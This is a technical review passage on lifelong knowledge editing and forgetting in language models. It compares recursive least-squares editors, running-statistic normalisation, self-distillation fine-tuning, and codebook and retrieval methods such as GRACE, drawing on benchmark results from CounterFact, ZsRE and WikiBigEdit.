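History-agnostic updates can all point in the same direction, so their total can grow in proportion to the number of edits. With history regularisation, A grows as keys accumulate, and the t-th step is at most C_rC_k/(αt). Summing these bounds gives a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/t, so the total grows at most logarithmically. In a joint fit, B and A both grow in proportion to t, so their ratio stays bounded. If C_rC_k/α is 1, the upper bounds after 10,000 edits are about 10.2 for history-regularised updates and 1 for batch-equivalent ones.

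The bounds assume that the lengths of keys and residuals stay limited and that the keys keep covering every direction. The first assumption fails when a model is close to collapse, because its keys and residuals then grow with its weights. The second can't hold for the edits alone in a typical experiment, because 10,000 keys can't cover 14,336 directions, so the logarithmic and constant bounds describe the long run better than the first 10,000 edits. The example that reaches the logarithmic bound repeats the same key with the same residual, which wouldn't happen if the editor measured its remaining error.

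The experiments follow the predicted order. History-agnostic editors collapsed within a few hundred edits. With history-regularised MEMIT, the norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as edit success and language understanding fell. Several other methods that shrink or project each update after calculating it delayed the collapse of a history-agnostic editor by only a few hundred edits. The batch-equivalent editor's weights were still growing slowly at the end of the test. In Qwen3-8B, the norm of the first edited layer rose from 170 after 1,000 CounterFact edits to 212 after 10,000, while the norms of the other four rose by 4% to 12%.

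### Ten thousand edits, one at a time

The main experiments applied 10,000 edits in sequence, with a separate update for each. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results with the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT.

| Score (%) | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 5,000 | CounterFact, 10,000 | ZsRE, 1,000 edits | ZsRE, 5,000 | ZsRE, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 98.8 | 95.7 | 91.3 | 94.8 | 93.4 | 90.9 |
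| Generalisation | 54.4 | 51.6 | 49.0 | 89.1 | 86.7 | 84.5 |
| Locality | 11.3 | 9.9 | 8.8 | 38.2 | 37.8 | 37.2 |
| MMLU | 72.5 | 72.5 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 74.5 | 70.5 |

Edit success fell by only 7.5 points on CounterFact and 3.9 on ZsRE as the number of edits grew tenfold. The small drop in MMLU may be noise. Every benchmark score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests that each benchmark used about 200 questions. A difference of two points would then be four questions.

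The locality score of 11.3% is probably so low largely because of how Liu and colleagues calculate it. They define locality in the usual way, as unchanged answers, so an unedited model should score 100%. Yet in their tests on Llama-3-8B, SERAC, an editor that does not change the model's weights, scored 21.6%. None of its edits had succeeded, so it was effectively the original model. The batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scored nearly the same, at 20.8%. No such baseline is available for Qwen3-8B, so the damage done by the first 1,000 edits is unknown. The fall from 11.3% to 8.8% still means that the model lost about a fifth of the unrelated answers it had been getting right.

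An edit counts as successful if the required answer is the model's most probable output, which is a stricter test than comparing two answers. But the success scores still need some caution because they don't come from the WILD protocol, under which many editors do much worse.

After 6,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, the batch-equivalent editor had 96.4% edit success, compared with 64.6% for HSE, the best of the other weight-changing methods in that comparison. LoRA fine-tuning on one edit at a time had zero edit success after 300 edits. Most other groups report much better results for fine-tuning, so the settings probably contributed to this one.

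Rounding errors can prevent sequential updates from exactly matching a joint fit. The fastest version of the recursion updates the inverse of A at each edit with the Sherman–Morrison–Woodbury identity. In 32-bit arithmetic, its rounding errors built up, and edit success on CounterFact after 10,000 edits was 81.2% instead of 91.3%. Calculating a fresh inverse at each edit but still updating the weights recursively gave 88.2%. Of the three methods, only the one that added up A and B and calculated the weights from W₀ at every step matched the joint fit.

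The fast version has a published running time of 9 hours for 10,000 edits, compared with 15 to 28 hours for other methods. Finding keys and values takes about 8 of those 9 hours. The accurate version has to invert a large matrix for every layer it edits, which takes other editors about 3 seconds per edit across five layers. Updating in groups of 100 would make the inversion time negligible.

The guarantee has two further conditions. The key and residual of each edit must stay fixed, and each layer must have its own independent objective. MEMIT's usual procedure breaks both, because changing layer 4 alters the keys that reach layer 5. Liu's group therefore tested the recursion with that procedure too, using two ways of choosing the target values:

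| Edit success after 10,000 edits, Qwen3-8B (%) | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, all edits in one batch | 92.1 | 91.3 |
| Recursion, targets from the original model | 89.7 | 88.8 |
| Recursion, targets from the current model | 93.8 | 98.3 |

When the targets were computed from the current model, the sequential updates no longer matched the joint update exactly, but they had higher edit success. This is possible because the joint update minimizes only the squared error on a fixed set of key-value pairs, a proxy for whether the model answers correctly. Recalculating each target lets the editor respond to changes made by earlier edits.

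### RLSEdit: soft fitting and soft preservation

The same recursion had appeared ten months earlier. Engineers have long used it, under the name recursive least squares, to update estimates as new measurements arrive. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, applied it to model editing as RLSEdit. In the notation above, they minimise

Σ_i ‖Wk_i − v_i‖² + λ²‖W − W₀‖² + μ²‖(W − W₀)K₀‖²

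The first term fits all the edits so far. The second penalizes changes to the weights, and the third penalizes changes to the outputs for a set of preserved keys K₀. ROME forces each new edit to fit exactly, and AlphaEdit forbids changes to preserved outputs. RLSEdit softens both requirements, so it can accept a small error on one in exchange for a large improvement on the other.

Apart from the second term, this is the objective that Liu's group later used, and the resulting update is the same:

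W_t = W_{t−1} + (v_t − W_{t−1}k_t)k_tᵀS_t⁻¹

where S_t plays the role of A_t and also includes λ²I. For Qwen2.5-7B, Wang and colleagues got the best results with λ = 0, which removes the second term entirely. On Llama-3-8B, removing it lowered edit success only from 89.9% to 87.0%, although μ was also smaller in that test.

They made 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, using CounterFact's original scoring:

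| Score (%) | Llama-3-8B, edit success | Llama-3-8B, generalisation | Llama-3-8B, locality | Qwen2.5-7B, edit success | Qwen2.5-7B, generalisation | Qwen2.5-7B, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 74.8 | 64.5 | 39.7 | 65.7 | 56.5 | 45.2 |
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 | 53.1 | 51.4 | 51.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 58.3 | 51.8 | 94.1 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| RLSEdit | 89.9 | 72.8 | 60.6 | 94.5 | 68.6 | 73.4 |

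MEMIT's scores are all close to 50%, about what choosing between the two answers at random would give. RLSEdit has a large lead over AlphaEdit on Llama, but the two nearly tie on Qwen. A programming exercise illustrates the difference on Llama. The task was to write a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given threshold. With AlphaEdit, the model still solved it after 2,000 edits. After 4,000 it used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", after 8,000 it compared each number with itself, and after 10,000 it produced no usable code. With RLSEdit, it still wrote a correct function after 10,000 edits.

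The order of the edits would make no difference in an exact joint fit, but it seems to have mattered for RLSEdit. At the end of the sequence on Llama, edit success was 71.2% for the first 500 edits and 81.3% for the first 4,000, compared with 89.9% overall. Other editing methods kept even fewer of the early edits. RLSEdit changes five layers of Llama, so outdated keys are a likely cause here too, although the first 500 edits could also have been harder than average.

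Wang and colleagues also find that if λ and μ stay fixed as the stream grows without limit, their influence relative to the edits shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and the weights eventually depend on the edits alone. MEMIT's preservation weight has the same problem. At 15,000, it gives ordinary text one and a half times the influence of 10,000 edits, but only 15% of the influence of 100,000. Developers can prevent this by increasing the preservation weight as edits accumulate. However, each new edit then has less influence relative to the old edits and ordinary text, so the model becomes harder to correct wherever their keys overlap.

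### Lifelong normalisation

Some editors survive very long sequences without keeping any record of earlier keys. Ma and colleagues studied several of them in May 2026, including UltraEdit and RLEdit, and traced their stability to a shared step that they call lifelong normalisation. For each edit, the editor takes the key h that enters the matrix and the gradient g of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. From each number in these two lists, it subtracts a running mean over all the edits so far, then divides by a running standard deviation. UltraEdit then finds the update that minimises

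‖ΔH − G‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

where H contains the keys of the current batch only, and G contains their normalised gradients, with the sign reversed and some rescaling. RLEdit passes the normalised values through a small network first. Only the running means and standard deviations carry over from one batch to the next.

Subtracting the mean removes the push that many edits have in common, perhaps towards short factual answers. Steady pressure of this kind in one direction causes erosion. Suppose one edit has the gradient (5, 1, 0), another has (5, 0, 1), and the mean over many edits is (5, 0, 0). The two gradients overlap strongly, with an inner product of 25. After the editor subtracts the mean, they become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles.

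It also explains how early edits can help later ones. The first estimates of the mean and standard deviation are unreliable because they come from few examples, but they improve as edits accumulate. Ma and colleagues prove that the error in the mean shrinks towards zero, and that updates for unrelated edits then become nearly perpendicular on average. Their proof assumes that all edits come from one distribution and that the gradients change less and less over time. A service whose users keep moving to new topics may not meet these conditions. The proof limits the expected size of each update but not of their total. If 10,000 updates were equally large and exactly perpendicular, they would add up to a change 100 times as large as one of them.

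StableEdit improves its early estimates of the running statistics by making a few extra edits before the main sequence begins. It also accounts for correlations between the numbers in each gradient. After 17,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in batches of 100, edit success was 81.2%, compared with 79.6% for UltraEdit, 63.2% for AlphaEdit and 24.9% for the unedited model. After 500,000 edits, StableEdit's success rate was 72.4%. StableEdit took 0.10 seconds per edit, while AlphaEdit took about 6 seconds. When the preliminary edits came from an unrelated medical dataset, scores on the main datasets changed by an average of only 0.43 points, so these edits seem to help mainly by improving the running statistics, regardless of the facts they contain.

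StableEdit's normalisation also matters for plasticity. Removing it on Mistral-7B lowered edit success from 78.9% to 39.1%, exactly the unedited model's score, and left the other scores close to the unedited model's. The updates had become too small for the model to learn much, so for this editor, at least, the apparent collapse is a failure to make the edits.

Batch size may also matter. In Ma's tests, RLEdit had 91.1% edit success after 20,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in batches of 100. When Liu's group made one edit at a time, RLEdit scored 93.8% after 300 edits and zero after 6,000.

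## Training on the model's own outputs to reduce forgetting

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers that someone else wrote, such as an annotator's "Windhoek". This is off-policy training, where "policy" means the model viewed as a source of outputs. In on-policy training, the current model generates answers to the new questions, and the update makes it more or less likely to generate them again. Replay with generated text also uses the model's own outputs, but to rehearse old behaviour rather than to learn something new.

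Most on-policy training is reinforcement learning. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to the same question and gives each a reward. In its simplest form, answer i gets the weight

A_i = r_i − (average reward of the group)

where r_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training raises the probability of answers with positive weights and lowers the others.

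### Why reinforcement learning moves the model less

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, in separate experiments on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. GRPO used only a right-or-wrong reward, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings to compare those that had learned the new task equally well.

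As accuracy on the new task rose, average performance on six general benchmarks stayed almost the same with GRPO but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The drop was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains in accuracy came with large losses on the benchmarks.

They measured drift as the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over the new task's inputs x:

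drift = average of D_KL(π₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

Developers can calculate this drift without any old data. To test how well it predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to label even digits with any even digit and odd digits with any odd digit. They then checked how well it still recognised pictures of clothing. Drift alone explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In the language models it explained 71%.

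Changes in the weights predicted forgetting less well. In the small network, their total size explained 34% of the variation in forgetting, and a version weighted by Fisher information explained 58%. This casts some doubt on elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes the Fisher-weighted change, but a weak correlation across finished runs doesn't prove that the penalty fails.

A small example shows why reinforcement learning drifts less. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network gives 50% to "4", 10% to "0" and 40% to "7", and that both "4" and "0" count as right. Reinforcement learning can remove "7" and keep the other two in proportion, which gives 83% to "4" and 17% to "0". Supervised training with "0" as the label for every even digit moves all the probability to "0". Both networks are now always right, but the KL divergence from the original is 0.51 after reinforcement learning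 and 2.30 after supervised training.

Shenfeld's group prove that keeping only a model's correct samples gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original. Under idealised conditions, which real networks don't fully meet, reinforcement learning converges to the closest always-correct distribution the model can represent. The proof measures closeness by KL divergence with the trained model as the first argument, as in the example. Drift measured this way explained 93% of the forgetting in the small network.

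The small network forgot less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning when its labels were chosen to be correct and as close as possible to its own predictions. In a chemistry experiment, training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO, while an off-policy method that also learned from wrong answers performed much like ordinary fine-tuning, so learning from mistakes does not explain GRPO's advantage.

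### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and it needs the model to succeed sometimes. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, developed a form of on-policy training that uses demonstrations instead of rewards. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), relies on a model's ability to use information in its prompt. For a question x and a demonstration c, it works as follows:

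1. The current model, acting as the student, sees only x and writes an answer y.
2. A copy of the model, acting as the teacher, sees x, c and an instruction to respond in its own way. It writes nothing, but calculates its next-token probabilities at each position in y.
3. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position.
4. The teacher's weights φ move slightly towards the student's weights θ: φ ← αθ + (1 − α)φ, with α between 0.01 and 0.05.

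Suppose the student writes "The capital of Namibia is Namibia". The teacher's predictions mostly match the student's through "is", so training hardly changes the student's predictions for those tokens. At the next position, the student gives "Namibia" a probability of 90% and "Windhoek" 1%, while the teacher, which has the right answer in its prompt, gives "Windhoek" 95%. Because training compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, the update can raise the probability of "Windhoek" even though the student never wrote it.

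The method works only if the demonstration improves the teacher without making it very different from the original model. On tool-use questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% unaided and 100% with the relevant demonstration in its prompt. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether SDFT can teach new facts by using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about each article, and the teacher saw both the article and the answer. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

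| Score (%) | All details correct | Correct but possibly incomplete | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Further training on the articles | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the answers | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91 | 100 | 100 |

SDFT nearly matched a model that could read the right article. When the teacher saw only the article and not the answer, the strict score fell from 89% to 75%. These scores measure learning. The researchers tested forgetting separately, on three skills. In the next table, the general score is the average of the six benchmarks from *RL's Razor*.

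| Score (%) | Chemistry | General, after chemistry | Tool use | General, after tool use | Medicine | General, after medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then repair | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

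The repair stage trains the fine-tuned model on its own answers to general prompts, with the original model as teacher. SDFT learned more and forgot less than either baseline. When one model learned all three skills in turn with SDFT, it kept the earlier skills while learning the next. With supervised fine-tuning, performance on each skill dropped as soon as training moved on to the next.

On-policy sampling accounts for part of this. When the student imitated a fixed set of answers written by the same teacher, it did better than with ordinary fine-tuning but did not match SDFT. The method also needs a capable model. On chemistry, it scored below supervised fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but 4 points above it at 7 billion and 7 points above it at 14 billion. Training took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. Students sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text",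 which make sense only for the teacher, and the researchers suppressed these by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss.

### The dispute over SDPO

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which uses the same student and teacher roles without expert demonstrations. The teacher instead receives a correct solution that the student found in another attempt, or feedback on the current attempt, such as an error message from a failed program.

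Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% on programming problems after training on them with SDPO, and 41.2% after training with GRPO. Its average on tests of other abilities fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO and to 41.8% with GRPO, so the model learned more and forgot slightly less with SDPO.

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on four tasks in sequence and found the opposite. The table shows the average over ten benchmarks.

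| Average score (%) | Before training | After mathematics | After science | After tool use | After coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.6 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| SDPO, teacher frozen | 61.6 | 64.3 | 67.0 | 59.0 | 52.6 |
| SDPO, teacher updated by 5% per step | 61.6 | 60.6 | 55.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

After one task, GRPO and SDPO with a frozen teacher performed almost equally, which agrees fairly well with the original study. They diverged at the third task, tool use. SDPO with a frozen teacher scored 55.5% after training on that task alone, but only 37.4% when mathematics and science came first, below the untrained model's 48.9%. Earlier training had therefore made the model worse at learning a new task as well as at retaining old ones.

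The version with the fast-moving teacher collapsed and endlessly repeated the command that puts a box around a final answer. The mathematics and science prompts required this box, while the tool-use prompts required a different format. Wang and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the student overuses a token, the teacher picks up this overuse, and the next update makes the token even more likely. Randomly leaving three-quarters of the tokens out of the loss only partly prevented the collapse, and the average after the third task was 23.5%.

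Both groups found that the teacher must be stable. In the programming experiment, accuracy was 36.1% when the teacher was always identical to the current student, 48.8% when it was frozen, and 49.3% when it moved 1% of the way to the student at each step. Wang and colleagues found that a 5% rate did damage even when the model trained only on mathematics. They then updated the teacher only every ten steps, moving it 40% of the way to the student, which is about as far as the 5% rate would move it in ten steps. The average score on five benchmarks rose from 65.3% to 71.8%.

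Freezing the teacher did not prevent the decline over four tasks, so its probabilities must be reliable at each token as well as stable. When SDPO trained on the model's reasoning about mathematics as well as its final response, accuracy on competition problems was 38.1% instead of 56.4%. A long argument contains many tokens that have little to do with whether the answer is right. Training on reasoning helped with tool use, where the reasoning is short and has a fixed structure. In the original experiment, error messages from failed programs identified specific faults, which may have made the teacher's signal more reliable than a correct solution alone would have.

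The comparison with GRPO is also flawed because SDPO ran with ten times GRPO's learning rate, following the settings in the original paper, and larger steps could account for some of the extra drift. They probably don't account for all of it, because SDFT used similar learning rates and kept its three skills. Wang's group did not test SDFT. Plain supervised fine-tuning did even worse than SDPO in a sequence of three tasks on another Qwen model, ending with an average of zero, compared with 11.6% for SDPO and 71.8% for GRPO.

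### When theory favours on-policy data

Wang and colleagues prove that self-distillation lacks the guarantee in *RL's Razor*. GRPO rewards any successful answer equally, while the teacher in self-distillation prefers answers that resemble the material in its prompt. Let P₀ be the original model's distribution over answers, B the distribution that the teacher's targets produce, and Q the closest distribution to P₀ with the same success rate as B. Then

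D_KL(B ‖ P₀) − D_KL(Q ‖ P₀) = D_KL(B ‖ Q)

The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's distribution matches Q exactly. In the even-digit example, a teacher with "0" in its prompt might give 70% to "0" and 30% to "4". Its answers would always be correct, but its KL divergence from the original would be 1.21, compared with 0.51 for the closest solution and 2.30 for pure imitation.

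Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a model that produces an old behaviour with probability β and a new one otherwise. If the two don't overlap, the loss from imitating new examples alone is

log(1 / (1 − β)) + a term that does not depend on β

The first term is 2.3 when β is 0.9, and zero when β is zero. Training therefore keeps reducing β until the old behaviour disappears, even if the model still represents it perfectly. If a share λ of the training examples show the old behaviour, the best β becomes λ, which is why replay helps.

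Their on-policy objective preserves the old behaviour, but its target distribution already includes that behaviour. Sampling from the current model isn't enough if the target leaves the old behaviour out. In self-distillation, the target comes from a teacher that is a copy of the model, so it normally retains much of the old behaviour. A teacher that has drifted no longer provides this protection.

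Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, treat reasoning as a path through a graph, in which a few difficult steps connect groups of easy ones. Their teacher gets hints about only the difficult steps, so self-distillation changes the model's choices at those steps and leaves the rest alone. Supervised fine-tuning changes every step along the demonstrated path and can overwrite paths that older tasks use. In an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, self-distillation learned probability problems while preserving performance in algebra, and supervised fine-tuning did not.

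The proof that self-distillation doesn't forget assumes that the model already takes each difficult step with some small probability, and that different tasks don't require different choices at the same difficult step. Preserving the model's existing behavior also preserves some of its errors, which supervised fine-tuning can remove. The model may not learn steps it almost never reaches, even when its overall accuracy looks high.

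### From skills to single corrections

Corrections often violate both of Uemura and Suzuki's conditions, because the model gives the right answer a negligible probability and a new answer may contradict an old one. The low probability is a more immediate problem for GRPO, because all the weights are zero in a group with no correct answers, and the model learns nothing from it. If the model answers "Windhoek" once in 1,000 attempts, about 94% of groups of 64 answers contain no correct one.

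Self-distillation avoids this problem because the teacher has the answer in its prompt. The disaster experiment shows that a model can learn facts this way even when its accuracy starts at zero. But the experiment used facts that were new to the model and had many questions for each article, whereas an edit usually has one. A correction also has to replace an answer the model already gives, and the teacher may not fully shift to the new answer, especially if it is false, as in CounterFact.

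The argument about drift is also weaker for single corrections. Reinforcement learning stays close to the original model by choosing among many successful answers, but if only one short answer is acceptable, it has the same target as imitation. If the original model gives that answer a probability of 0.001, any model that always gives it has a KL divergence of at least 6.9 from the original on that question.

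The loss may hardly differ at the decisive token either. In the earlier example, supervised fine-tuning pushes up the logit for "Windhoek" with a gradient of 0.99. SDFT's gradient is 0.94 if the KL divergence puts the teacher first, so the two methods should disturb related facts to a similar degree. If it puts the student first, the gradient is 0.09 and shrinks towards zero as the student becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Shenfeld's group started their theory from the student-first version but found the teacher-first version worked better in practice.

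A more plausible benefit for corrections is that the model keeps its usual way of answering, which training on a stream of bare answers could erode. Supervised fine-tuning of the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions without worked reasoning shortened its responses from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300 and lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT on the same data shortened responses only to about 4,200 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7%.

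Hübotter and colleagues updated a model repeatedly on a single question. They chose programming problems that the original model almost never solved in 64 attempts, and applied SDPO to the feedback from each attempt. The model needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance of success. Their aim was to find an unknown solution, whereas in model editing the correct answer is already known.

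None of these experiments tests whether early corrections survive a long stream of single corrections. SDFT's results make it worth trying on such a stream, particularly with a large model and true corrections, but they do not show that it would retain thousands of edits. A teacher frozen at f₀ would lack the earlier corrections and could pull the student back towards old mistakes on related questions, while a teacher that closely follows the student could amplify its quirks. Using f_{t−1} as a fixed teacher during update t would avoid both problems within that update, though errors could still build up across updates.

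## Keeping corrections outside the weights

All the remedies so far limit the damage from changing weights that other answers depend on. Developers can instead leave the deployed model f_0 unchanged, store each correction separately, and apply it only to the inputs it concerns. Practitioners' exception lists for known problem inputs work this way, but they miss reworded questions. The hard part is deciding which inputs a stored correction should cover.

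Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason for leaving the weights alone. A layer's outputs vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the variation along the strongest direction was about 40 million times that along the weakest. If an edit shifts the output by c_k along direction k, its relative size is

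R_k = |c_k| / (σ_k/√n)

where σ_k/√n is the typical size of the output along that direction, measured on n sample inputs. A shift of 0.01 is negligible where outputs typically reach 10, but it is ten times the normal size where they reach 0.001. They argue that such distortions build up over a sequence of edits and disrupt the layers that follow.

This shows that some directions are easy to distort, but not that the model relies on them. CrispEdit works by moving the weights in directions that barely affect predictions. Larger distortions went with lower edit success for ROME and MEMIT (rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.96), but the relationship was weak and not significant for AlphaEdit (−0.20). Experiments with methods that leave the weights unchanged provide better evidence for that approach.

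### How GRACE stores a correction

GRACE, the method that Hartvigsen and colleagues developed, puts a lookup table inside the model. It wraps one layer and gives it a codebook, in which every entry has three parts:

- The key is the activation that reached the layer when the model made the error, meaning the list of numbers passed on by the layer before.
- The value is a list of numbers to use instead of the layer's own output.
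- The radius ε is the distance from the key within which the value applies.

For each new input, GRACE finds the key k_i nearest to the incoming activation h. The layer's output is then

v_i if d(h, k_i) < ε_i, and f_l(h) otherwise

where v_i is the stored value, d is the ordinary straight-line distance and f_l is the unedited layer. The later layers turn the stored value into the corrected answer. Reworded questions often produce similar activations, so one entry can cover several wordings.

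GRACE trains only the value, taking up to 100 gradient steps on the usual fine-tuning loss while all the model's weights stay fixed. In a model that generates text, the value replaces the layer's output only at the last token of the prompt.

When a correction arrives, GRACE compares its distance d from the nearest key with that key's radius ε_i and a starting radius ε_init:

- If d is greater than ε_i + ε_init, or the codebook is empty, GRACE adds an entry with radius ε_init.
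- If d is smaller and the nearest entry already gives the required answer, GRACE widens that entry's radius by ε_init.
- If d is smaller but the answers differ, GRACE splits the space. It adds an entry and sets both radii to d/2.

Suppose the entry for "Windhoek" has a radius of 1, and ε_init is also 1. If a reworded question about Namibia is 1.5 away from the entry, the radius widens to 2. If a question at the same distance were about Zambia, with the answer "Lusaka", the "Windhoek" and "Lusaka" entries would each have a radius of 0.75.

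The published rules fail when someone corrects the same question twice, for example when a company changes its chief executive again. The distance between the two entries is then zero, so both get a radius of zero and neither applies. Developers would have to delete the old entry first, which is easy because they can inspect and edit the codebook without changing the model.

### A thousand corrections to a small model

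Hartvigsen and colleagues compared GRACE with continual-learning methods on a 60-million-parameter T5 model trained to answer Natural Questions. They made 1,000 ZsRE edits one at a time. The F1 scores below, which give partial credit for overlapping words, were measured after the last edit.

| Method | Original-task retention | Edit retention |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.82 |
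| Fine-tuning with EWC | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Periodic retraining on past edits | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| MEND | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Defer | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| GRACE | 0.69 | 0.96 |

GRACE kept nearly all of the model's original ability and nearly all of the edits. EWC's penalty on changes to important weights didn't help. Defer, which learns when to replace a layer's output and what to replace it with, ended with the same scores as the unedited model, so it seems to have corrected nothing. MEND was at a disadvantage because it normally trains on sample edits beforehand, and here it had none.

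The retraining row shows the effect of replaying edits without upstream data. This method periodically goes back to the original model and fine-tunes it on all the past edits. The model fitted the edits almost perfectly but lost more than half of its score on the original task, a larger drop than with plain fine-tuning. The damage comes from a training loss that contains a thousand edits and nothing from Natural Questions. It can't come from a long chain of updates, because each retraining starts from the original model. Replay protects the kind of example that is replayed, and upstream accuracy held up in Lin's experiment, where the replayed examples included upstream questions.

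Upstream data isn't always necessary, though. When Hartvigsen's group edited the classifier of court documents, retraining on past edits scored 67% on older documents and 83% on the edits, while plain fine-tuning scored 52% on both. The edits and the older documents belonged to the same classification task, so retraining on the edits probably also gave the model some training on the original task. LocFT-BF also kept general capability mostly intact on ZsRE without upstream data, by training one well-chosen part of a much larger model.

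GRACE's high edit retention is weak evidence of how it handles wordings that never appeared as edits. The 1,000 edits were 200 questions in five wordings each, and the model received a correction for any wording it got wrong. The repetition also kept the codebook small, at 137 entries containing 0.35% as many numbers as the model has weights. In another experiment, the researchers edited GPT-2 XL to replace 1,392 false sentences in biographies with true ones. Almost every edit had a different answer, and GRACE needed 1,341 entries.

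That experiment was otherwise GRACE's best. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 16.0 on ordinary web text before the edits and 15.8 after all of them. Plain fine-tuning raised it to 1,449.

A model's answers can change even when its weights are fixed. On the older court documents, accuracy fell from 99% to 81% with GRACE, because an entry's radius can take in documents that the classifier was already getting right. In tests on unseen rewordings of ZsRE questions, larger starting radii generalised better but interfered more with the original task. The radius therefore controls GRACE's trade-off between plasticity and stability.

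### Half a million facts from Wikidata

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, tested editing at a scale closer to what a deployed model would need. They compared successive snapshots of the public fact database Wikidata from February to July 2024 and automatically turned new and changed facts into questions. Their dataset, WikiBigEdit, has 506,035 question-answer pairs, split into eight steps of 26,790 to 121,754 pairs.

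For each step, the tests include the edited questions, plain rewordings, and versions in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. Locality questions cover similar facts that should stay the same. Two-step questions combine two edited facts. For example, if podcasts are named after the iPod and Apple makes the iPod, a two-step question could be "Who makes the product that podcasts are named after?"

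On Llama-2-7B, the specialised editors ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred edits. Applying 10,000 edits in one batch with MEMIT prevented the collapse, but the model then answered fewer of the edited questions correctly than before editing. WISE, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a copy of one matrix as a side memory (*HoReN*, 2026), lasted longer. It kept up with retrieval for about 500 edits, but its accuracy fell back to the unedited model's within 10,000.

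Thede and colleagues also tried two general-purpose approaches on five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One was low-rank fine-tuning with LoRA, making ten passes over each step's questions. In one version, they merged the result with the base model after every step:

w_merged = 0.75 w_base + 0.25 w_adapted

Merging keeps a quarter of the change from each step and starts the next step from the merged model. Reptile, which Abbes and colleagues combined with replay, limits updates in much the same way.

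The other approach was retrieval-augmented generation ("retrieval"). It stores every question and answer as text, along with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question's meaning. For a new question, it finds the two stored questions with the most similar embeddings and adds them and their answers to the prompt. The table averages the published results over the five models.

| Accuracy (%) | Unedited | LoRA | LoRA with merging | Retrieval |
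|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited questions | 45.4 | 52.8 | 63.3 | 97.1 |
| Plain rewordings | 43.3 | 47.2 | 58.3 | 84.3 |
| Rewordings in character | 37.7 | 39.2 | 53.2 | 72.6 |
| Two-step questions | 40.1 | 36.7 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| Locality questions | 45.0 | 37.7 | 55.7 | 54.1 |

Retrieval's near-perfect score on the edited questions is expected, since the store contains those exact questions. It still led by a wide margin on reworded questions, but it had almost no advantage on two-step questions and scored slightly below merging on locality. Locality here measures accuracy, not whether answers stayed the same, so the score could rise above the unedited model's.

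The accuracy figures are probably too high. Thede and colleagues count 82% of the questions as unsolved before editing, which is hard to reconcile with an unedited accuracy of 45%. Ikram's group measured an accuracy of only 9.3% on the same dataset when an unedited Llama-3 model generated its answers freely. Partial credit for individual tokens would explain the difference.

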